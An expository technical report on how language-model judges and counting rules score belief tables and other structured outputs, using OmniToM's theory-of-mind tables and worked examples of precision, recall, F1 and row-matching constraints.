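# How reliably language models grade belief tables and other structured outputs

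## Belief tables and the task of grading them

Many language model tasks require a structured answer, such as the attributes of a product, the facts in a document, or the beliefs of each character in a story. Evaluators compare the model's table or list with a prewritten reference. The two seldom agree in wording and often differ in the number of rows, so evaluators have begun to use a second language model to match rows that mean the same thing. The final score therefore depends on this second model and the counting rules, as well as on the model being tested.

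Belief tables, a demanding case, come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or wrongly believe. The classic test is a false-belief story: Alice and Bob are in a room with an object in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the object to a safe. Bob still believes the object is in the box. Most benchmarks check this with a question such as "Where will Bob look?", which a model can answer correctly while getting other beliefs in the story wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one man moves a shirt from a box to a drawer after another man has left. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions about the story correctly, but its belief table wrongly stated that the man who stayed believes the absent man knows about the move.

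### What a belief table contains

A belief table sets out the whole situation. Each row names an actor, states one thing which that actor takes to be true, and gives the order of the belief, meaning how deeply it nests one mind inside another. Here are eight of the 21 rows in the worked example that Bawatneh and colleagues give for Alice and Bob:

| Actor | Belief | Order |
|---|---|---|
| world | There is an object in a box | 0 |
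| world | Bob leaves the room | 0 |
| world | Alice moves the object to the safe | 0 |
| Alice | The object is in the safe | 1 |
| Alice | Bob thinks the object is in the box | 2 |
| Bob | The object is in the box | 1 |
| Bob | Alice thinks the object is in the box | 2 |
| Bob | Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box | 3 |

Rows for the special actor "world" record what the story presents as fact and have order 0. A belief about the world has order 1, a belief about someone else's belief has order 2, and so on up to order 3. Bob's first row is false but still belongs in the table, because the table records what he believes. The actor column is part of each row's content, so the same sentence is a different claim under Alice than under Bob.

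Twenty-one rows is a lot for a story of four short sentences, and some of them are judgment calls. The story mentions the safe only when Alice uses it, after Bob has gone, but the full table includes a row for Bob's belief that there is a safe in the room. Alice has one row placing the object in the box and another placing it in the safe because she believed each at a different time, and only the order of the rows distinguishes the two times. Another careful reader could have written a shorter or longer table without misunderstanding the story.

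### OmniToM's task and its gold tables

OmniToM gives a model a story and asks for the complete table. The model is told to first list the narrated facts, then find all the actors, then write down each actor's beliefs about the world, and finally their beliefs about one another's beliefs. It sees no worked examples. A later stage asks for labels on each belief, such as true, false or unknown, and software can check these exactly because they come from fixed lists. Extracting the table is open-ended, so checking the result requires a grader that can read.

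The benchmark has 895 stories, all from an earlier multiple-choice benchmark called ToMBench, and 22,343 gold rows, or about 25 per story. The gold table is the reference, and the predicted table is what the tested model returns. The number of rows ranges from 12 for stories about persuasion to 47 for deliberately ambiguous ones. About a third of the rows are narrated facts, 57% are first-order beliefs, and half a percent are third-order beliefs.

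Claude-Sonnet-4.5 wrote these gold tables for all 895 stories, and nobody audited the finished set separately. Bawatneh and colleagues chose the model using tables that people had written for 21 other stories, three from each of seven categories. Two experts worked on each of those 21 stories independently and then reconciled their versions; of the 430 rows they reviewed, 360 needed no remark. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored highest against these tables, with an F1 (defined below) of 72.88 out of 100.

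Saving labor this way is understandable, given that the project had already taken about 1,100 hours of human annotation. But a model that scored 100 would have reproduced Claude's reading of the stories, which, by the benchmark's own measure, falls well short of reproducing the experts'. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced Claude's tables with those of the runner-up, Mistral-Large, the scores of all seven models they regraded rose by 1.6 to 7.1 points, and the top two models swapped places. Gemini-2.5 Pro has the best score against Claude's tables, 61.63. All the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is no guide to current ones.

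### Why comparing strings fails

Checking whether each predicted row is identical to a gold row is not enough to grade a table, because the same event can be worded differently, as in "Bob leaves the room" and "Bob goes out." Rows can also differ in granularity. A model may write one row where the gold table has two, or split one gold row into several.

The same problem occurs with much simpler outputs. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) lists answers that were in the right format but failed an exact comparison. In one, the model returned a book's correct ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". In another, it changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", adding a nationality that was not in the source text. Exact comparison marks both answers wrong, even though the first is faithful to the source.

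A looser comparison helps with the first kind of case but hurts with the second. *Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) recommends fuzzy matching for product data. The method compares the shorter string with every stretch of the longer one that has the same length, counts the single-character edits between them, and accepts the pair if the similarity reaches 80 out of 100. A gold value of "Fiji" scores 100 against the answer "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", as it should, but "country music artist" also scores 100 against the version with the invented nationality.

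The method would work badly for belief tables. "The object is in the box" and "The object is in the safe" score 87.5 by this formula because only three of 24 characters need to change, so a fuzzy matcher would accept the error that a false-belief story is meant to detect. "Bob thinks the object is in the box" scores 100 against "Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box" because the second sentence contains the first, although the two rows are one order of belief apart.

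### A language model as judge

The task needs a grader that attends to meaning, and the obvious candidate is a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs between kinds of grader. String checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Model graders handle free-form output at scale, but they can give different verdicts on the same answer and need calibration against people.

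A judge is a language model that decides whether predicted rows and gold rows mean the same thing. Its job is narrower than that of a model that rates the quality of an essay, because it is given the right answer. The evidence that models can do this for single answers is fairly good. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen graders, two of them simple string rules, assess the answers of nine models to 400 trivia questions. Human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Exact string matching fell 26 points short of that level, while the best language models came much closer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that, when given the reference answer, even the small model Qwen3-4B graded 800 responses to harder academic questions about as well as people did.

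In the trivia study, GPT-4 Turbo caught the error 98% of the time when an answer named the wrong person, but only 34% of the time when an answer was under-specified, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for "Edward VI". Judges have improved since 2024, but this weakness is still a concern for belief tables, where many rows are nearly right or give only part of the content. Tables also involve more comparisons. A judge compares a trivia answer with one question's reference answers, while 25 predicted rows and 25 gold rows make 625 possible pairs, though the actor column may rule out most of them.

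### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the eight rows above were the whole gold table, and a model returned these five:

| Actor | Predicted belief | Gold row with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| world | Bob goes out of the room | Bob leaves the room |
| world | Alice puts the object into the safe | Alice moves the object to the safe |
| Alice | The object is now in the safe | The object is in the safe |
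| Bob | The object is still in the box | The object is in the box |
| Bob | Alice has moved the object | none |

Each of the first four rows matches exactly one gold row, and no gold row matches more than one of them. The last row is wrong because Bob was not there to see the move.

Precision is the share of predicted rows that have a match, here 4/5 = 0.80. Recall is the share of gold rows that have a match, here 4/8 = 0.50. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

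F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers. A model that returned one correct row and nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8. The ordinary average would be 0.56, but F1 would be 0.22.

### Three decisions inside one grade

The example was easy to grade because no two predicted rows matched the same gold row. Suppose the model adds a sixth row, under Bob: "The object has not left the box." Someone has to decide whether this means the same as the gold row "The object is in the box". If it does, two predicted rows match the same gold row, and someone also has to decide whether to count both matches or only one. Counting both raises precision to 5/6 and F1 to 0.625, so the model gains slightly by repeating itself. Counting only one lowers precision to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, even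 though the judgment of meaning is the same. The earlier choice to report F1 rather than recall also matters, because the extra row doesn't change recall.

A single grade involves three decisions: whether two rows mean the same thing, which matches count, and how to turn the matches into a number. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt et al., 2023) showed that a wide range of established metrics have this structure. In its account, the steps are to define a similarity between items, pick the set of pairs with the highest total similarity under some constraint (for instance, that each item may have at most one partner), and divide that total by the size of one table or the other to get precision or recall.

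Benchmarks divide this work differently. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), which asks models to list all the members of a set, first pairs items that are identical after minor clean-up. A language model then judges the remaining items, accepting aliases, abbreviations and translations as matches, and a fixed procedure pairs each item with at most one other. OmniToM uses a single call to have the judge both decide which rows are equivalent and match them across the two tables. For each row, the judge returns how many rows in the other table match it, and only the final arithmetic happens outside the model.

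### What a grading error looks like

In the five-row example, suppose the judge fails to recognize that "still in the box" and "in the box" describe the same belief of Bob's. Matches fall from four to three and F1 from 0.62 to 0.46. A reader would take the lower score to mean that the model had lost track of Bob's false belief, and could not tell from the score that the judge had made the mistake. Each row counts for less in a longer table, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient repeats the error across stories.

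Real benchmarks show effects of this size. Dwivedi and Soni graded 6,400 extracted product attributes twice, once with exact matching and once with fuzzy matching. Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.496 to 0.617 and narrowed the gap between it and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.017 to 0.005. They also estimated that 23% of the exact-match failures were really correct answers. This estimate is less reliable because they counted an answer as correct whenever the fuzzy matcher accepted it, and the matcher can accept wrong answers, such as a wrong nationality.

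Changing the judge can have the same effect on the grading of a belief table. Bawatneh and colleagues normally use GPT-5 as the judge. When they had Llama-3.3 70B grade the same predictions against the same gold tables, F1 rose by 14 to 19 points for all five models compared. Qwen3 32B, for example, went from 51.6 to 70.4. Under GPT-5, the best and worst of the five models are 15 points apart. The order of the models stayed the same apart from one swap, so a ranking can be more stable than the scores it is based on. GPT-5 also agreed with human graders more often than Llama did, which is a reason to prefer its lower scores but doesn't prove them right.

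A grader can also be too harsh, even when it doesn't use a language model. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and grades their answers automatically. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's developers checked one strong agent's failures by hand. Eight of the failed tasks were actually correct. Some had been marked wrong because of tiny rounding differences, others because the agent had used a valid method that nobody had foreseen. After the developers corrected these grades and removed one impossible task, the agent's accuracy rose from 78% to 95%. The same faults had been much harder to see when the best agents scored around 20%.

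## Ways in which predicted rows and gold rows correspond

Two tables can divide the same beliefs into rows differently, so one predicted row may cover two gold rows, or two predicted rows may cover one gold row. Even a judge that reads every row correctly needs a rule for handling these cases, and evaluators can choose from several.

### Similarity, matching and constraint

Chen and colleagues express these rules as versions of a single optimization problem. For a predicted table P and a gold table G, a similarity function φ(p, g) scores each pair of a predicted row p and a gold row g from 0 to 1, and identical rows score 1. If rows have several columns, φ can be a product with one factor per column. For a belief table, one factor can be 1 when the actors are the same and 0 when they differ.

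A matching M is a set of such pairs. Among all the matchings that the rules permit, the framework takes the one with the highest total similarity:

S(P, G) = max over permitted M of Σ φ(p, g), summed over the pairs (p, g) in M

The constraint fixes how many partners a row may have:

| Constraint | Gold rows per predicted row | Predicted rows per gold row |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | at most one | at most one |
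| Many-to-one | at most one | any number |
| One-to-many | any number | at most one |
| Unconstrained | any number | any number |

If the judge answers only yes or no, φ is always 1 or 0 and S is a count. Under many-to-one, S is the number of predicted rows that match at least one gold row. Under one-to-many, it is the number of gold rows that match at least one predicted row. Without a constraint, it is the number of matching pairs. Under one-to-one, it is the size of the largest set of matching pairs in which no row appears twice, and finding that set takes a separate algorithm when several rows match the same row.

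### The office example

Bawatneh and colleagues illustrate their matching with a one-sentence story. Xiao Hong wants to move to a bigger office, but her colleague Xiao Li occupies it. The predicted table and the gold table have six rows each:

| Actor | Predicted rows | Gold rows |
|---|---|---|
| world | p1: Xiao Hong wants to change to a bigger office | g1: same wording as p1 |
| world | p2: The bigger office is occupied by Xiao Li | g2: same wording as p2 |
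| world | none | g3: Xiao Hong and Xiao Li are colleagues |
| Xiao Hong | p3: same wording as p1; p4: same wording as p2 | g4: Xiao Hong needs the bigger office that Xiao Li occupies |
| Xiao Hong | p5: Xiao Hong needs to persuade Xiao Li to vacate the office | g5: Xiao Hong must persuade Xiao Li to leave the bigger office |
| Xiao Hong | p6: Xiao Li might vacate the office if persuaded | g6: Xiao Li may swap offices if Xiao Hong persuades him |

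OmniToM calls the number of matches the judge returns for a row its MatchCount. All six predicted rows have a MatchCount of 1. Among the gold rows, g4 has 2 because p3 and p4 each express part of it, g3 has 0, and the rest have 1. The predicted and gold counts each add up to six because every match pairs one predicted row with one gold row.

The paper gives these counts but no score for the example. The scores below are simple arithmetic on the counts and do not appear in the paper:

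| Counting rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows with any match | 6/6 | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| Strict one-to-one pairs | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| All matching pairs, divided by the size of each table | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 |

OmniToM uses the first rule. Every predicted row has some support in the gold table, so precision is perfect. Recall is 5/6 because the model left out that the two are colleagues.

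Under strict one-to-one matching, g4 can match only one of p3 and p4. The other counts as an error, even though Xiao Hong does believe it. Recall stays at 5/6 because one match is enough for g4. The model loses a sixth of its precision because it wrote two sentences where the gold table has one.

The last rule gives the model a perfect score, even though the model's table does not include the fact that Xiao Hong and Xiao Li are colleagues. The extra match for g4 offsets the missing match for g3.

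All three scores assume that the six matches are right, but the last one, between p6 and g6, is debatable because vacating an office is not the same as swapping offices. If a stricter judge rejected it, the first rule would give a precision of 5/6, a recall of 4/6 and an F1 of 0.74. In a table this short, that one judgment lowers F1 by 0.17, twice the difference between the first two rules.

### Counting pairs or counting covered rows

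Counting matching pairs and counting covered rows give the same total only under one-to-one matching. Otherwise, the number of pairs can exceed the number of rows. If a gold table has two rows and a model writes the first one four times, there are four matching pairs, and dividing by the two gold rows gives a recall of 200%. Capping recall at 100% would only hide the fact that the second gold row is missing.

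The same problem arises in image segmentation, where software outlines objects such as cells or tumors and evaluators compare the outlines with reference ones. *Redefining Instance Matching* (Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) solves it by counting regions instead of pairs. A reference region counts as found if it has at least one match and as missed if it has none. A predicted region without a match counts as a false positive. Found and missed regions then always add up to the number of reference regions, whatever the constraint.

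OmniToM also counts rows, treating any row with a nonzero MatchCount as matched. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, its precision and recall are:

precision = S(many-to-one) / |P|

recall = S(one-to-many) / |G|

Here |P| and |G| are the numbers of rows in the predicted and gold tables. The formulas use a different, relaxed constraint for each half of the score, and only the instruction to the judge to prefer one-to-one matches discourages multiple matches. A MatchCount above 1 has no direct effect on the score. A predicted row that covers three gold rows counts once in precision, and the model benefits because three gold rows now have a match.

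OmniToM and Großkopf and colleagues still differ on precision. Suppose a model writes one row that correctly covers three gold rows, plus three rows that are wrong. OmniToM's precision is 1/4, because one of the four predicted rows has a match. Großkopf and colleagues count the gold rows found against the false positives, which gives 3/(3 + 3) = 1/2, so a correct row raises precision more when it covers more gold rows. Both definitions are valid, but a paper that reports "precision" should state which one it uses.

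### Fragments and repetitions

In a many-to-one match, the predicted rows can be fragments of the gold row or repetitions of each other, and the two cases should be treated differently. In the office example, p3 and p4 are fragments of g4, since one has Xiao Hong wanting the office and the other has Xiao Li occupying it. If the model had instead written "Xiao Hong needs the larger office Xiao Li is using" and "The big office Xiao Li has is the one Xiao Hong needs," each row would express all of g4, and the second would repeat the first.

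If the judge accepts both matches, each predicted row has a MatchCount of 1 and the gold row has a MatchCount of 2, whether the model split the gold row into two fragments or stated it twice. Splitting is hardly a fault in a task that asks for minimal statements, since the fragments together cover the whole gold row, but a repeated row adds nothing.

One way to tell a redundant row from a fragment is to delete it and check whether the remaining rows still express the whole gold row. If they do, the deleted row was redundant; otherwise, it was a fragment. The test also handles mixed cases. If the predicted rows are "Xiao Hong wants a bigger office" and "Xiao Hong needs the office that Xiao Li occupies", deleting the first loses almost nothing, but deleting the second loses the fact that Xiao Li occupies the office.

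OmniToM leaves this distinction to the judge. The prompt tells the judge that when several rows fit the same partner, only the closest may be matched to it, and the others get a MatchCount of 0 unless they match a different row. A compound row may match two or three rows, but only if each captures "a distinct part" of its meaning. A judge that follows both instructions gives p3 and p4 a match each and gives a repetition none. Bawatneh and colleagues write that their two-way alignment keeps paraphrases from being credited more than once, but this protection comes from the prompt. If the judge accepts a repetition, the formulas count it as a correct row.

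Evaluators also disagree about how heavily to penalize repetition. *BenchIE* (2021) uses a rule that falls between the two compared in the office example. It is a benchmark for open information extraction, the task of turning a sentence into short statements of the form (subject; relation; object). Its gold standard groups all acceptable versions of a fact together. A system gets credit once for each fact it covers, however many versions it produces, and only a statement that fits no fact counts as a false positive.

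In the earlier example of Bob's repeated belief, the extra row raised precision above 0.80 if both matches counted and lowered it if only one did. Under BenchIE's rule, precision would stay at 0.80 because there would still be four covered facts and one false statement. This rule seems the fairest for finding out what the model believes about the story, since a repetition is neither new nor false. But it doesn't penalize padding the table with repetitions.

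### Compound rows

The opposite case is a compound row, a predicted row that states several things the gold table lists separately. *CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019) gives an example from open information extraction. For the sentence "I ate an apple and an orange", the gold standard has one row for the apple and one for the orange. One system returns a single row with both fruits, and another returns only the apple.

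An older scorer, OIE2016, matches rows one-to-one and gives both systems a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the first system gets no credit for mentioning the orange. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore let several gold rows share a predicted row when they compute recall, which this report calls one-to-many matching. They keep one-to-one matching for precision, which still penalizes systems for near-identical rows. With this method, the first system has a recall of 1 and the second a recall of 0.87.

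The second system's recall is high even though it left out the orange, because CaRB compares words. "I ate an apple" shares three of its four words with "I ate an orange", so the missing row still gets 0.75. The compound row's precision is 0.57 because only four of its seven words belong to the gold row it is paired with. Combining the published figures into F1 gives about 0.73 for the system that mentioned both fruits and 0.93 for the second system. A judge that compares meaning would not match the apple with the orange. One-to-many matching would then give the compound row an F1 of 1 and the incomplete answer 0.67, while one-to-one matching would give both 0.67.

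Requiring one-to-one matching can also reverse a comparison between real systems. *OpenIE6* (2020) describes an extraction system with an optional component that splits sentences at words such as "and" before extraction. The evaluation includes a version of CaRB that keeps the same word-based similarity but uses one-to-one matching for recall as well as precision. Adding the component lowers F1 from 54.0 to 52.7 under the original CaRB but raises it from 42.8 to 46.4 under the one-to-one version. Among older systems, OpenIE5, which splits conjunctions, is 3.6 points behind OpenIE4 under the original CaRB and 2.2 points ahead under the one-to-one version.

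CaRB lets an unsplit row cover two gold rows, so splitting it adds little recall, and a wrong split lowers the score. Under one-to-one scorers, an unsplit row can cover only one gold row, so splitting it is the only way to get credit for the other. *OpenIE6* concludes that CaRB penalizes wrong splits too much and that the one-to-one scorers penalize them too little.

To settle the matter, two of the paper's authors checked the extractions from 100 sentences with conjunctions, without knowing which system had produced each one. The splitting component raised the number of correct extractions from 131 to 222 and precision from 77.9% to 78.8%, so most of the splits are good. But splitting one correct compound row into two correct rows raises the count even if the content is the same. The human check is therefore biased toward small rows and can't show which constraint is fairer.

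### How often compound rows occur in OmniToM

Compound rows are uncommon in OmniToM overall. GPT-5, the judge, graded 121,985 predicted rows from nine models. It gave 35% of them no match, 61% one match and 4.3% two or more. It gave 37 rows four matches, although the prompt allows at most three.

The share of predicted rows that match more than one gold row varies widely between models. It was 0.5% for Gemini-2.5 Flash, which wrote about 27 rows per story, and 13.7% for Qwen3 32B, which wrote about ten. A strict one-to-one rule would therefore lower Qwen's score much more. A rough estimate from the published counts is that Qwen's F1 would drop from 51.6 to 45.4 and Gemini Flash's from 57.5 to 57.2, which would double the gap between them. This estimate pools all the stories and assumes that no two predicted rows share a gold row.

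There is good reason to be lenient when a model puts two beliefs into one row. Claude wrote the gold tables with an instruction to split compound statements into separate rows. The prompt for the tested models defines a belief as a minimal proposition but leaves out that instruction. A model that combines two beliefs has followed its instructions imperfectly, but one-to-one matching would count the second belief as missed.

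A lenient judge can mark rows as compound when they aren't. In the human grading that Bawatneh and colleagues used to choose their judge, only 62 of 4,715 rows (1.3%) had more than one match. Those predictions came from Qwen3 32B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral-Large. For the same three models in the full benchmark, GPT-5 gave several matches to 7.8% of predicted rows. The stories were different and the prompts may have been too, so the gap is only suggestive. If part of it comes from an overly generous judge, recall is too high, especially for models that write short tables.

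### Groups that split and merge at once

Dropping the constraint altogether, so that every row keeps all its matches, makes errors hard to interpret, as Großkopf and colleagues explain. If a line connects each predicted row to every gold row it matches, then under the other three constraints each connected group of rows is either a single pair or a star, with one row in the middle and its partners around it. The model has split a gold row if that row is in the middle, and has merged several gold rows if a predicted row is in the middle.

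Without a constraint, a group can contain two or more rows from each table. Here is a variation on the office example, with made-up rows:

| Predicted rows | Gold rows |
|---|---|
| pA: Xiao Hong needs the bigger office that Xiao Li occupies | gA: Xiao Li occupies the bigger office |
| pB: Xiao Hong must persuade Xiao Li to leave | gB: Xiao Hong needs the bigger office and must persuade Xiao Li to leave it |

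Both tables contain the same three propositions: Xiao Li has the office, Xiao Hong needs it, and Xiao Hong must persuade Xiao Li to leave. The tables divide these into rows differently. Gold row gA contains the first proposition and gB the other two, while predicted row pA contains the first two and pB the third. The model has therefore made both a merging error, by combining gA with part of gB, and a splitting error, by dividing gB between two rows.

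Such groups can also hide omissions. If the model had left out pB, both gold rows would still have a match through pA, and recall would be 2/2 even though the need to persuade Xiao Li was missing from the predictions. OmniToM's judge should reject the match between pA and gB, because pA covers only part of gB. It is hard to check whether the judge does this, because it returns a number for each row, not a list of pairs. In a table of 25 rows, a reader usually can't tell from the MatchCounts alone whether a 2 belongs to a star or to a tangle like this one.

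Großkopf and colleagues leave many-to-many matching out of their framework for this reason, and suggest comparing the two complete divisions of the image instead. For text, the nearest equivalent is to break both tables into atomic rows, each stating exactly one proposition, before matching. In the example, that would give three predicted rows and three gold rows, each with one partner.

### Choosing a constraint

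One-to-one matching is the right choice when each row stands for one thing in the world, such as a patient or an invoice. Two records for the same patient are an error, and so is one record that combines two patients. Most table benchmarks have rows of this kind. *DTBench* (2026), which tests the extraction of tables from documents, matches rows one-to-one by maximum total similarity, and so does *Beyond Tables* (2026), which tests the construction of whole databases. Neither matches rows by their order, because a single missing row would cause every later row to be matched with the wrong one.

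The strict rule penalizes tables whose rows describe a different unit from the gold rows. *Beyond Tables* counts the cells of an unmatched predicted row as hallucinations. If a model splits one correct record into two rows, the cells of at least one are counted this way, although the model invented nothing. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) reports a medical table in which a model replaced summary rows with entries for individual patients and also added six columns that the gold table lacked. The paper calls the result clinically reasonable, but it scored 0. When the prompt specified the columns, the same model scored 0.64. The columns may explain the whole difference, so the case is weak evidence about rows. It does suggest a simple remedy, since strict grading is much easier to justify when the prompt specifies what each row should represent.

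Many-to-one matching suits tasks where several predicted rows can legitimately split one gold item. Chen and colleagues give the example of systems that return single mentions of a person while each gold item is the set of all mentions, so "Xiao Li" and "her colleague" both belong to one gold item. Großkopf and colleagues recommend it for long, thin objects that a model recovers in several adjacent pieces. The rule unfairly penalizes models that merge rows, since a compound row can still match only one gold row. It also gives too much credit to models that repeat themselves, because it treats repetitions and fragments alike.

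One-to-many matching fits when the boundaries between gold rows are somewhat arbitrary and a combined answer is just as useful. It gives full credit for the apple and the orange in one row. But if the predictions split a gold row, it counts every fragment after the first as an error, and a long or vague row can get credit for gold rows it barely overlaps with. Word-based similarity makes this worse. In BenchIE's comparison, a deliberately naive extraction system has a recall of 0.70 under CaRB and 0.02 under BenchIE. The scorers differ in more than their constraints, so one-to-many matching may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that combining a loose similarity with a loose constraint is risky.

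The choice of constraint sometimes has little effect on scores. Großkopf and colleagues scored four image models on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, under each of the three constraints they accept. No model's overall score changed by more than about 1.1 points out of 100, and the ranking stayed the same, presumably because these models seldom split or merge objects in such photographs. The constraint matters when the tested systems differ in how finely they divide their output, as the systems in *OpenIE6* do, and Qwen and Gemini Flash in OmniToM.

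No single matching constraint suits belief tables well. Strict one-to-one matching is too restrictive because fragments and compound rows both deserve credit, but repetitions and tangled groups are good reasons to keep some constraint. OmniToM's written instructions come close to a sensible compromise. They allow a row one partner by default, or several for a compound row if each covers a distinct part, and the score counts covered rows. However, the judge has to apply these rules without writing out its matches, and it reports only totals. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, has its judge return the matched pairs, the missed gold items and the spurious predictions. Anyone who disagrees with the constraint can then apply another one to the recorded pairs and recompute the score.

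## Matching two whole tables in one judge call

OmniToM relies on its judge, GPT-5, both to interpret the rows and to keep the counts. For each story, GPT-5 receives the predicted table and the gold table in one prompt and returns both tables with a count beside every row. Grading nine models on 895 stories takes about 8,000 calls. Asking about one pair of rows at a time would take many more. For example, the full gold table for Alice and Bob has seven rows for the world, eight for Alice and six for Bob. A predicted table of the same shape would require 149 questions, even if software first discarded every pair with different actors.

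In a single call, the judge can also see all the rows that could match the same partner, which it must do to pick the closest. But it has to read, choose, count and copy in one pass, and a mistake in any of these steps usually shows up the same way, as a wrong number beside a row.

### From counts to a score

Bawatneh and colleagues count any row with a nonzero MatchCount as one matched row when they compute precision and recall. A model's benchmark score is its average F1 over the stories.

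Here are Bob's six gold rows from the full table, next to four made-up predictions. The counts are what a careful judge should return. Rows on the same line do not necessarily match.

| Predicted rows for Bob | Count | Gold rows for Bob | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1: There is a box and a safe in the room | 2 | g1: Alice is in the room | 0 |
| p2: The object is in the box | 1 | g2: There is a box in the room | 1 |
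| p3: The object is still inside the box | 0 | g3: There is a safe in the room | 1 |
| p4: Alice thinks the object is in the box | 1 | g4: The object is in the box | 1 |
| | | g5: Alice thinks the object is in the box | 1 |
| | | g6: Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box | 0 |

Row p3 gets nothing because p2 already has g4. For these rows alone, precision is 3/4, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.71.

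### The story and the actor column

The prompt has seven steps. Step 1 lets the judge use the story only to resolve ambiguities, such as pronouns and aliases, and to recognize paraphrases. The judge sometimes needs the story for this. For example, in the story about the shirt, Llama-3.3 70B gave Xiao Gang the row "he moves the shirt to the drawer", which is hard to match without knowing who "he" is.

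A judge that has read the story may treat two different statements as equivalent. Suppose a model writes, under Alice, "Bob did not see the object move", and the gold row is "Bob thinks the object is in the box". The first statement explains the second in this story, so the judge may accept the pair. But the statements differ, because someone who missed the move could have heard about it later.

Steps 2 and 4 let the judge ignore cosmetic differences between actors' names but forbid it to merge two gold actors or match rows across actors. Suppose a model writes "The object is in the safe" under Bob, but the gold table has that exact row under Alice. A judge that matched the two rows would give credit for a wrong belief. The prompt repeats the rule against matching across actors several times, presumably because identical wording is a strong cue to match.

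The rule can also be too strict. OmniToM tells the tested models that an actor can be a character or a group, so a model might write "There is a box in the room" once, under "Alice and Bob". The gold table lists that belief separately under Alice and under Bob. Neither name matches "Alice and Bob", so a judge that follows the prompt returns 0 for a belief that both characters hold.

When the judge fails to match an actor's name, more rows go unmatched than when it fails to match a single belief. In one worked example, a girl called Rebecca hints to her father that she wants a dog, and the gold table lists him as "Rebecca's father". If a model writes "Dad" and the judge fails to connect the two, all four of his rows in the 11-row gold table go unmatched.

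Step 3 asks the judge to treat the "world" rows conservatively, usually matching them one-to-one and allowing only minor differences in wording. This can conflict with the later rule for compound rows. The story begins "Alice and Bob are in a room", and a model that copies this sentence writes one row, while the gold table has two, "Alice is in the room" and "Bob is in the room". The copied row should match both under the compound rule, but a judge that gives more weight to step 3 will allow only one match.

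### Picking the closest free row

The judge does most of the matching in step 5. If a clearly equivalent row exists, the judge takes the "single best match among currently-unmatched target rows". In the same step, if several rows could match the same partner, only the closest one stays matched to it.

The judge can wrongly accept a near-paraphrase. Suppose g5 is already matched and the judge comes to another row saying that Alice thinks the object is in the box. The most similar unmatched row is g6, which has nearly the same words but one more level of nesting. The right answer is 0, because the best remaining match may still be a bad match.

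Some real predictions are just as close. For a story about a printer, Mistral-Large wrote two rows in which a woman named Linda believes the printer is "super easy to use". Brackets mark one as her belief before trying it and the other as her belief after an hour of error messages. Only the first is correct. A judge that overlooks the words in brackets will treat both as the same belief.

The comparison can also miss errors in chronological order, because the judge prompt has no instruction to compare the order of rows. Alice's gold rows include "The object is in the box" and, later, "The object is in the safe". A model that lists them in reverse gets two matches, although its table, read in order, has her ending up with the wrong belief. Penalizing the model would still be unfair, because only the prompt used to build the gold tables specifies chronological order.

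The judge can also use one gold row twice. Rows p2 and p3 both have the same meaning as g4, and if the judge fails to account for g4's match with p2 when it grades p3, it gives both rows a 1. Precision for Bob's rows then rises from 3/4 to 4/4.

A subtler failure depends on the order in which the judge matches rows. Suppose the predicted world rows are "The object ends up in the safe" and "Alice puts the object into the safe", and the gold rows are "Alice moves the object to the safe" and "The object is in the safe". A lenient judge might match the first prediction to the first gold row. The second prediction then has no suitable gold row left, although a different pairing would have matched both. The rule about competing rows would fix this, but only if the judge revises its earlier choice.

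Language models do make this kind of mistake. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) gave seven models two groups of people with ranked preferences and asked for a stable one-to-one matching, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. An answer was invalid if it gave anyone two partners. Stronger reasoning models gave fewer invalid answers, but with 50 people on each side, even they often returned an invalid matching or none at all. When everyone on one side had the same preferences, which makes the problem much simpler, the models almost never gave anyone two partners.

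*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) has a smaller version of the task, with five to ten students and a rule that lets several students share a partner. In one setting without retries, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the constraints 64% of the time, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B did so 99%.

Finding a stable matching is much harder than keeping track of which rows are already matched, and an actor in a belief table often has fewer than ten rows. GPT-5 is also newer than these models. So GPT-5 probably reuses a gold row only occasionally in OmniToM, and is more likely to do so when a table is long and has many similar rows. It ran at a low reasoning setting. A medium setting barely changed its agreement with human graders, but that measure depends only on whether a count is zero, so it would miss many bookkeeping errors.

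### Deciding what counts as compound

Step 6 makes an exception for compound rows, which may have two or three partners. Row p1 is a typical compound row. Llama-3.1 8B wrote a very similar one for another story: "There is a box and a briefcase in the parking lot."

If the judge gives p1 only one match, g3 goes unmatched and the model seems to have missed Bob's belief about the safe. The opposite error is to find two beliefs where there is only one. A lenient judge could match p4 with g6 as well as g5 because both are about what Alice thinks. But p4 doesn't mention what Alice thinks Bob thinks, so the model would get credit for a third-order belief it never wrote down.

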